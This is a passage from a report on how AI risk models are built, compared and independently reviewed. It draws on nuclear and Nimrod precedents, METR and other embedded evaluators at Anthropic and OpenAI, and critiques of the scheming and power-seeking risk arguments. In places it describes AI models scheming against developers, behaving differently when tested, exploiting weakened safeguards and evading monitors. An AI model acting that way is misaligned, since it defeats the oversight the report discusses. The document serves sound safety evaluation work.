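The formula needs two numbers that are hard to find. Reviewers might use errors discovered later in similar analyses to estimate how often such analyses contain serious errors. The chance of disaster if the argument fails is harder to estimate, because a flawed argument can still reach a true conclusion. If that chance is one in 10,000 instead of 1%, the total chance of disaster is only 1.1 in a million. The formula is therefore better for showing that a claim of extreme safety needs more support than for producing a replacement figure.

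### Two ways to model AI-assisted cyber attacks

Researchers have proposed two rather different structures for modelling how criminals and states might use AI in cyber attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the scenario-based procedure from the first section to nine kinds of attack, from phishing (sending deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money) by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states.

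*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables with arrows leading to it. Its example, also about phishing, includes the AI's skill with language and the company's email filters, and ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email.

The nine scenario models are technically Bayesian networks too, so the real differences are in what each team puts in the diagram.

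| | Nine scenario models | Phishing network |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | Expected loss in dollars a year | Probability of an outcome, meant to show how close a risk threshold is |
| Shape | A chain of steps that must all succeed | A web of causes that influence one another |
| Dependence | Each step depends on the one before and on the AI's test scores | A variable can depend on several others |
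| Defenders | Do not respond to attackers' use of AI | Filters and other defences are variables |
| Partial success | Left out | Possible, because a variable can have several levels |
| Numbers | Filled in for all nine | Illustrative only |

The scenario models allow for dependence between the steps of an attack. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one. In the three-step attack, this would give the right answer if the experts pictured an attacker who had succeeded at every earlier step. An expert who thought only about the previous step might put the chance of getting the data out at 0.5 instead of 0.8, because some people who can reach a database could never have broken into the network. The estimate for the whole attack would then be 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 instead of 0.04.

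Murray and colleagues also draw all the numbers for each run of their simulation from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together instead of being mixed with an optimist's low ones. This preserves the dependence between an expert's estimates, which simpler simulations lose. The model's structure still cannot represent an attacker who partly succeeds at a step, and they say that a completely new type of attack would need a different approach.

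A network can include more of these influences, but each one increases the number of probabilities the modellers must provide. A variable that depends on five others, each with four levels, needs probabilities for 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they cannot directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other. Jackson's team has built only small illustrative networks, so nobody can yet compare its estimates with Murray's.

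### How defences can reverse a result

Murray and colleagues leave out defenders' responses because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others that shows how much this choice could matter. In the experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on a link in phishing messages that an automated AI system had written, compared with 12% for traditional messages. An AI model used as a detector caught about 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms.

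In a model without new defences, the click rate would rise from 12% to 54%. In a model where every company uses the detector, fewer than 3% of the AI-written messages would get through, and about 1.5% of all those sent would lead to a click. The same experiment therefore supports either a more than fourfold rise in the click rate or a fall to an eighth of its original level, depending on whether the modeller includes the detector.

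Neither extreme is realistic, because some companies will not buy the detector and attackers will learn to write messages that evade it. If no messages evaded it, the detector would have to protect about 80% of recipients to bring the click rate back to 12%. It may therefore be most useful for the two teams to find out how quickly companies are adopting such filters, and a survey could help.

### When only the estimators differ

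In a full benchmark exercise on an AI risk, separate groups would each choose their own model structure. The study by Murray and colleagues includes a narrower comparison, in which nine human experts and five experts simulated by one language model supplied numbers for the same model of ransomware attacks on small companies.

The human and simulated experts gave similar estimates of the chance of success at each step, differing by less than 6% on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, where the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated experts' estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were all 70% lower, their total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of the human figure, or about one thirty-seventh. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the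 total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

Both groups used the same diagram, so this disagreement comes entirely from their numbers. If two teams with different diagrams disagreed by a factor of ten, they would need to try each other's numbers before attributing the difference to structure.

Comparing the nine scenarios also exposed a fault in the method. In two of them, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI at the level of late 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts had reasoned that unreliable tools might hinder an attacker, which is possible. But they had also replaced the wide, lopsided ranges in the no-AI estimates with narrower, more even ones. This removed the small chance of a very large loss, which lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to the attack. Someone who saw only the espionage model might have concluded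 that AI reduces the risk of espionage.

### The workshop's case for several models

Participants at the 2026 workshop were moving towards agreement that AI risk needs several models instead of one unified model. One of the two reasons Jackson and colleagues give is that different decisions need different models. A regulator who wants to know whether a system exceeds a limit needs a model that is clear around that limit, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that shows accurately how each safeguard works.

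A comparison also shows how much the answer depends on the structure of the model. Readers can have more confidence in results that are similar across models with different assumptions. If the results differ, modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Researchers in climate science, epidemiology and weather forecasting already use Bayesian model averaging, according to the workshop report.

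Weather forecasting is a poor precedent for setting the weights, though. Forecasters learn every day whether it rained, so they can give more weight to the models that have predicted well. Nobody has a similar record for catastrophes caused by AI, so modellers can run several models but lack the evidence to weight them reliably.

The report also argues that agreement on rankings may matter more than agreement on totals. Two models might give very different figures for yearly damage and still rank the same safeguard first. Similarly, the teams that analysed the ammonia store in the ASSURANCE exercise agreed more about which accidents were most likely than about how likely they were.

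Rankings can still differ when a safeguard acts on the disputed part of the structure. Suppose the company in the three-step attack can afford only one of two measures. Stronger passwords would halve the chance of a break-in. With a separate security system around the database, skill at the earlier steps would no longer help an attacker get the data out, so attempts to do so would succeed only one time in ten.

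| | No measure | Stronger passwords | Separate security system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
| Dependent steps | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.005 |

If the steps are independent, the separate system achieves nothing and the passwords are the better choice. If the steps are dependent, the separate system is better because it leaves a quarter as much risk as the passwords. A company that wants to rely on the models' rankings agreeing should therefore check that they agree for the particular measures it is considering.

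### Shared omissions and convenient choices

Rival models can all leave out the same thing. In the fraud example from the first section, the analyst missed attacks on a shared payment provider. Ten teams that all missed them might estimate the yearly loss at between $8 million and $12 million when the true loss was $50 million. Their average would look well supported, and the between-model variance would be small, because it measures disagreement only among the models being compared.

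Rival models of AI risk could easily all leave out the same thing, because modellers rely on many of the same sources. Bayesian updating cannot correct a shared omission, because a model that nobody included starts with a weight of zero, and multiplying zero by any amount of evidence leaves it at zero. Draper considered reserving some probability for "other" possibilities but found no principled way to decide how much to reserve or what those possibilities would predict.

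An average can also hide the fact that one model's estimate is unacceptably high. If the company's limit for the three-step attack were 0.03, the equally weighted average of 0.0205 would be below it, although one of the two models gives a risk of 0.04. A decision-maker who saw only the average would not know that the company meets the limit only if the steps are close to independent.

Whoever picks the models has even more influence than whoever sets the weights. A developer could build nine slightly different versions of the independent model, add one with dependent steps, and give all ten equal weight. If the nine versions all came out near 0.001, the average would be 0.0049, the same as if the developer had openly given the dependent model a weight of 10%. Equal weights seem impartial, so a developer who chose the models to get a low figure could easily defend the choice. Someone who wanted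 an alarming figure could instead include many versions of the dependent model and only one independent model.

Analysts can limit this by grouping models that share a disputed assumption, then dividing the weight first among the groups and then within them. The nine independent versions would then share half the weight, and the average would return to about 0.02. Draper also suggests including an alternative model if it would be reasonably probable given the data and its predictions differ substantially from those of the models already included. Nine near-copies would fail the second condition, but a model that includes defenders' use of AI would probably meet both.

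## What does independent review catch, and who could provide it for AI?

Comparing rival models does not reveal a scenario that every modeller has overlooked. An outsider may notice it if they can see the work and have a reason to look. Independent review means examination by people who did not build the risk model and do not depend on its result. The nuclear industry has long experience with such review, beginning with a review of the Reactor Safety Study.

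### The Lewis committee

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that a reactor's fuel would overheat and melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Critics attacked both the study and the way its team had handled comments on the draft. Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the regulator with misgivings, particularly about the Executive Summary. In July 1977, the NRC set up a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist.

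The NRC asked the group to clarify what the study had and had not achieved, assess the outside comments and the replies to them, examine the state of the method, and advise whether and how regulators should use it. The seven members worked for a year and included past critics of the study, past defenders and people who had taken no side.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the study a conscientious and honest effort. They considered event trees and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain its margin of error was too narrow.

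The study allowed for an error of a factor of five either way, giving a range from one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years to one in 100,000. For 100 reactors, that is one every 40 to 1,000 years. If the factor should have been 20, the pessimistic end would be one every ten years. The group said five was too small but did not offer a replacement.

Several of its criticisms concerned the structure of the model:

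- The team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that made one kind of core melt ten times less likely, and many other reactors lacked it.
- The team had concluded that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added almost nothing to the risk. The group was not convinced.
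- The study dealt poorly with common cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once.
- The team had "smoothed" its results by adding to each category of radioactive release a tenth of the probability of the neighbouring categories.

Smoothing slightly raised the estimated risk. Lewis and colleagues called the smoothing plain wrong and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the estimate. People who distrust a model tend to look for errors in one direction, which is a good reason to include both critics and defenders in a review.

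To check completeness, the group asked whether the study had missed anything that would at least double the total risk. Analysts had recalculated several accident sequences since 1975 without finding a new one that large. Large commercial reactors had by then run for about 300 reactor-years, long enough that near misses might have begun to appear if the study had left out an important accident. The group knew of one possible near miss of this kind, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama.

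Some members concluded that unlisted accidents could raise the total by a small factor at most. Frank von Hippel, another member, questioned whether the method could justify such confidence for such a complex machine. The group also admitted that it had not checked the study team's claim that the many small scenarios the team had dropped added up to little.

The group found the study so hard to follow that outsiders struggled to trace a calculation through it. It judged the original peer review inadequate and blamed both sides for the poor quality of the debate. Anyone's letter counted as a peer comment, so good criticisms were overlooked among the bad ones. Some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality" and kept defending a control-rod calculation that the group thought indefensible.

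In January 1979 the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the Executive Summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. EPRI, the power companies' research institute, had also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* reports that the two reviews generally agreed, but argues that the study's figures were probably quite pessimistic and that, if they understated the risk, they did so by a factor of four at most.

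Two months after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A routine disturbance led to a small loss of coolant when a valve stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening. The 1975 study had identified disturbances, small losses of coolant and human error as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation gave these too little priority, but as reviewers they had no power to make the regulator act.

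### Peer review as a routine

Peer review is now a normal part of reactor risk assessment in the United States. Two engineering societies, ASME and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), publish a standard for these assessments, and the NRC looks less closely at a model if reviewers have checked it against the standard. A full review typically takes five or more people about a week at the plant, plus preparation. Most reviewers build similar models for other power companies or for consultancies. They must not have worked on the model they review.

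The standard covers structure as well as numbers. Analysts must use a systematic method, the plant's operating history and interviews with its staff to identify a "reasonably complete" set of events that could start an accident. They must also list the assumptions and sources of model uncertainty behind the result. A reviewer who notices a missing scenario can therefore cite a written requirement that the analysts have not met, rather than just offer an opinion.

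Reviewers then grade each observation as a "finding", which is a fault the plant needs to correct before the assessment is technically adequate, or a "suggestion", which is an optional improvement. A separate independent team can close the findings after checking the analysts' corrections. If a correction uses a new method, that part of the model needs another peer review, because a repair to the structure can introduce new errors.

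It is hard to say how often these reviews catch a missing scenario rather than just a badly documented number. Power companies mostly disclose findings when they ask the NRC to approve a change that relies on the risk assessment, so the evidence is scattered across individual applications. The reviewers also belong to the same profession as the analysts, so they know the usual methods well but may share the assumptions built into them.

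### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had probably touched an air pipe that was very hot. The design had contained this danger for decades.

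The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Its analysts had considered a fire in that part of the aircraft but rated it improbable. They had also left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

The Ministry of Defence's project team had hired another company, QinetiQ, as its independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had failed to read BAE's reports, sent an inadequately briefed representative to an important meeting, and supported the safety case anyway. He also found that people widely assumed an aircraft with some thirty years of service must be safe. QinetiQ was independent of BAE, but its client was the team that wanted the safety case finished. Its approval made the Ministry more confident in the document but added little scrutiny.

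### What a reviewer needs

The nuclear and Nimrod cases suggest five conditions for a useful review:

- **Access.** Reviewers need the working model, the scenarios that the analysts discarded and the reasons for discarding them. A polished summary is not enough, as the Executive Summary of the reactor study showed.
- **Competence.** They need to understand both the technology and the method, and they need time to read the documents.
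- **Freedom from the client.** The people who want the model approved should not choose the reviewers or be able to dismiss them.
- **A remit that includes scope.** In the fraud example from the first section, a reviewer who checked only the listed scenarios could correctly approve every one of them without ever mentioning the payment provider.
- **The right to publish.** Otherwise the client can ignore an awkward finding, and outsiders will know only that a review took place.

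Three Mile Island suggests one more, which is that somebody with authority has to answer the findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The most detailed published reviews of an AI developer's risk argument come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In 2025 Anthropic released a trial report on the risk that its models might act against people's intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. It released an internal review and a review by METR alongside the report. For its review, METR received an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the internal review.

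Anthropic's February 2026 risk report covered several risks, including the danger that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic argued that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research in any field was very low. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 staff.

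The table lists the seven objections in the updated version of METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR graded the objections, and the classification in the middle column was added for this report.

| Objection | Concerns | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| AI could speed up AI research dramatically without fully automating it | Missing pathway | Significant |
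| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous research | Logic | Significant |
| The lowest likelihood that staff could choose in the survey was "<50%" | Evidence | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their work | Evidence | Significant |
| Only 16 people answered | Evidence | Minor |
| The survey's wording could encourage low answers | Evidence | Minor |
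| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Evidence | Minor |

METR's example of the missing pathway is AI doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still choose the direction of research. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had not fully automated its research, even though progress might have become dangerously fast. A better survey would not have revealed this possibility, because respondents were asked whether the model could replace a researcher.

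METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Its agreement therefore doesn't show that the developer's argument was sound. An argument that reaches the right conclusion about one model by luck or with outside help may fail for the next.

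In an earlier version of its review, which covered the report as first received, METR (2026) also objected that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this and dropped the objection from the updated version, but kept both structural objections. Adding a pathway requires a new analysis, so it takes much longer than correcting a sentence about a survey.

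By the time the review appeared in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report nor the review covered. METR had much greater access when it examined Anthropic's next report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

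Both reviews covered only the section on automated research, so METR had no occasion to say whether the report was missing a section. Mowshowitz, who read the public version, found it odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report left cyber attacks out of its main threat models. He understood the argument that cyber attacks alone may not be catastrophic enough, but thought Anthropic still needed to address them. An outsider can sometimes notice a gap in scope without special access, provided the company publishes its list of threat models.

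### Reviewers inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company before release. The risk also depends on the company's monitors and procedures. And a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

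In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR much more access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes as "employee-like". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive information but cannot veto the conclusions. During METR's review in the spring, Anthropic could have vetoed publication entirely but did not.

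Redactions can still remove much of the evidence behind a review. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the redacted evidence themselves.

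In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on November 16 that it had made narrower agreements with four organisations. The table draws on the terms the evaluators published and those collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Evaluator | Subject | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
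| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | It sets its own priorities, but only within that training run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

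Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has only six weeks, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo says that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

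OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The choice of subject may limit these reviews more than the reviewers' access does. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. All four could be true even if an employee used a model to steal money or a foreign government stole the model. Apollo has good reasons to specialise, but somebody also has to check whether the list omits important claims. Transluce comes closest to doing this, since it will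 review the scope of OpenAI's tests, though only those for alignment.

The agreements also do not oblige a company to act on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

### What the law requires

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to considering four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They also commit to looking for other serious risks, writing scenarios for the ones they identify and using those scenarios in their risk models. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding.

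The code also calls for independent external evaluators to test the AI model, but the code does not entitle them to see the developer's scenarios and object to what is missing. A developer can go without these evaluators if its model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

Developers send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model, including how they assessed its risks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also demand more information and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It could use these powers to question a developer's set of risk scenarios, although the Act does not require it to.

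California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and use third parties to do so. When they release a new model, they must summarise the assessment and report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting very little outside involvement. The law gives reviewers no right to examine a risk model.

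The law itself also sets part of the boundary. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A thousand separate frauds costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage without meeting this definition. A reviewer who checked only for compliance would have no reason to object if a developer left them out.

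Jackson and colleagues point out that SB 53, like the European code, leaves the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. Someone reviewing an AI risk model who finds a missing scenario therefore can't cite a rule like the nuclear standard's, which requires a reasonably complete list. Legislators could borrow that requirement without settling which method is best. They could also require developers to tell reviewers which scenarios they rejected and why, and to answer each objection in writing.

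### Cost, secrecy and dependence

Embedded evaluation can be expensive. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That money covers a lot of testing, whereas the two objections about structure in METR's review of the February report needed no experiments. The review took a small team a little over seven weeks. A developer with a limited budget could start with a review of the argument.

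Companies also need to keep some information secret, including details that could help attackers. Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which people with more responsibility see more of the evidence. Under Transluce's agreement, for example, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report and the public will get a redacted version.

A reviewer can usually name a pathway missing from a risk model without revealing how a system works, so secrecy is a weaker reason for suppressing criticism of the model's structure. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's review of the February report, but it removed much of the later evidence about the pace of its research. When a scenario would give criminals ideas, a reviewer can publish its general type and send the details to the company.

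The shortage of reviewers is harder to solve. METR now works inside Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise. If METR overlooks a pathway, several companies may overlook the same pathway. Nuclear plants ease their own shortage of reviewers by lending one another staff, but competing AI developers would be reluctant to do this.

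Not every reviewer has to be an AI expert. An experienced reviewer of reactor models would quickly ask why two safeguards count as independent, and a fraud investigator might ask about the payment provider. A team could combine such people with a few specialists who know how the AI works. They would need less access to secret training methods than METR does, so a company could admit them more easily.

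The most serious objection is that reviewers may depend on the companies they review. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR.

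METR has publicly made a substantial criticism of Anthropic, that the company's evidence did not support its conclusion. But in both of its reviews of the sections on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, so those reviews don't show what would happen if an evaluator concluded that the risk was high and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

Money is another source of dependence. Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but it still needs the company's permission to enter the building. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may get a narrower agreement next time, or none at all.

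A regulator could remove much of this pressure by charging every large developer a fee, choosing the reviewers itself and guaranteeing their access by law. A developer could then no longer dismiss a reviewer for asking why a scenario was missing. The regulator would have to be competent enough to choose well, and the reviewers could still share the industry's assumptions.

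## Does it help to have someone try to prove the model wrong?

Independence gives reviewers less reason to approve a risk model, but it doesn't make them look hard for faults. In an adversarial review, finding faults is the reviewer's job. People organise such reviews in four main ways:

- A group appoints one member as devil's advocate. That person argues against the group's model, whatever they privately think, and the group then defends or revises it.
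- A second team builds its own set of scenarios from the same description of the system. The two teams compare their sets and account for each difference.
- In an adversarial collaboration, people who sincerely disagree work together to find out why, and look for evidence that would change their minds.
- Reviewers go through a safety case step by step and write down defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might fail. The developer then has to answer each one.

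### Assigned and sincere dissent

Most experiments on devil's advocates come from research on business planning. They usually compare the technique with an "expert" approach, in which staff experts present a plan and nobody is assigned to criticise it. Some also test dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a rival plan built on opposing assumptions. Richard Cosier, a management researcher, points out that a devil's advocate can criticise a plan without specifying an alternative, which dialectical inquiry requires.

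Early studies had conflicting results. Charles Schwenk combined their results statistically in two meta-analyses, *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* (1989) and another in 1990. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk later summarised the research as showing that both techniques improve on the expert approach.

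In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. A devil's advocate may therefore help with risk models, which depend on their assumptions, although a group can make excellent assumptions about the scenarios it lists and still miss a scenario.

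The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of her experiments. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from three other people but had been prepared by the experimenters. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for a high payment. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

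The participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of more support for their original view, instead of considering the question more widely.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the number and quality of the solutions that people produced. They tested devil's advocates who held the view they argued for, who held the opposite view, or whose view nobody knew. Sincere dissenters did better than all three. Nemeth explains in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

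The two sets of findings are compatible. A devil's advocate seems to be better than no critic, but someone who sincerely disagrees seems to be better still. If an AI developer already employs someone who thinks its risk model is wrong, that person should lead the criticism.

### Can critics find what is missing?

These experiments assessed plans, assumptions and solutions, but did not test whether a critic would notice a missing scenario. Research on "hidden profiles" comes closer. It gives each member of a team a clue that nobody else has, and the team needs all the clues to make the best choice. According to *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams often fail to share and use such information. A critic might draw it out, but the experimenters have ensured that someone in the room has it. In the fraud example from the first section, perhaps nobody in the room knows about the shared payment provider.

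Critics who start from a finished model also tend to focus on what it already contains. A team building a rival set of scenarios, like one building a rival catalogue of hazards, should therefore finish its first draft before reading the original.

An organiser could test this advice by removing three scenarios from a finished model. The organiser would give half the critics the shortened model and the other half only the description of the system, then count how many of the missing scenarios each half found and how many false alarms it raised.

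### Defeaters in safety cases

Defeaters come from eliminative argumentation, a method of building confidence in a claim by removing reasons to doubt it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three kinds. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is accepted.

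Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) makes a systematic search for defeaters part of writing a safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the framework to AI, explains that a case is incomplete until its developers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of that argument. The first three steps below come from the review, and the answer is invented.

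1. Claim: a scheming AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm.
2. Reason: people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm.
3. Defeater: in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. Nobody needed stealth to do this.
4. Answer: the developer limits the claim to AI models that cannot change widely used software, and supplies evidence that its access controls work.

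The answer can have defeaters of its own. For example, an employee might copy the model's code into such software without checking it. The exchange continues until the developer has refuted or openly accepted the remaining doubts.

The reviewers' second example was an error in trading software that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. This is weaker evidence because the loss was below their threshold for severe harm, which they had defined as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

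The review shows that critics can find missing pathways as well as weak arguments. The six reviewers described their own pathways to severe harm. In one, staff rely too much on an AI model and let safeguards weaken, and a later model exploits the weakened safeguards. In another, an AI model causes severe harm through ordinary unreliability, without scheming. The reviewers also found it unclear whether the safety case covered harm from a scheming model combined with human misuse.

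The work took about four person-months, but DeepMind only clarified the main claim at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft at the end. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work.

They also had a stake in the method. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and some of the faults they list are departures from its notation. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, yet they judged it by the standard for a release.

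Later work has used defeaters to question the structure of DeepMind's argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds a new safety case on that argument and lists each defeater, the part it targets and whether it is still open. One defeater is that an AI might use strategies no human would think of, so comparing it with skilled humans could understate the risk. This defeater is less serious for the new case, which relies more on controlling the AI. According to the paper, there is a strong argument for removing the whole branch about the AI's inability.

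### Six premises and a 5% risk

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on the risk that AI systems might seek power and permanently disempower humanity. He broke the argument into six premises, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. Open Philanthropy commissioned reviews of the report, and later paid for more reviews from 21 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction. According to Open Philanthropy, that contract cost $231,000, which included some further forecasts.

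The table gives both sets of estimates from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 58% |
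| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* objects that this method tends to produce low numbers. People like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they avoid extreme probabilities. If they give each step a probability of about 50%, multiplying six steps gives about 1 in 64, whatever the subject, while multiplying three gives about 1 in 8.

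Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* discusses a standard example, Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

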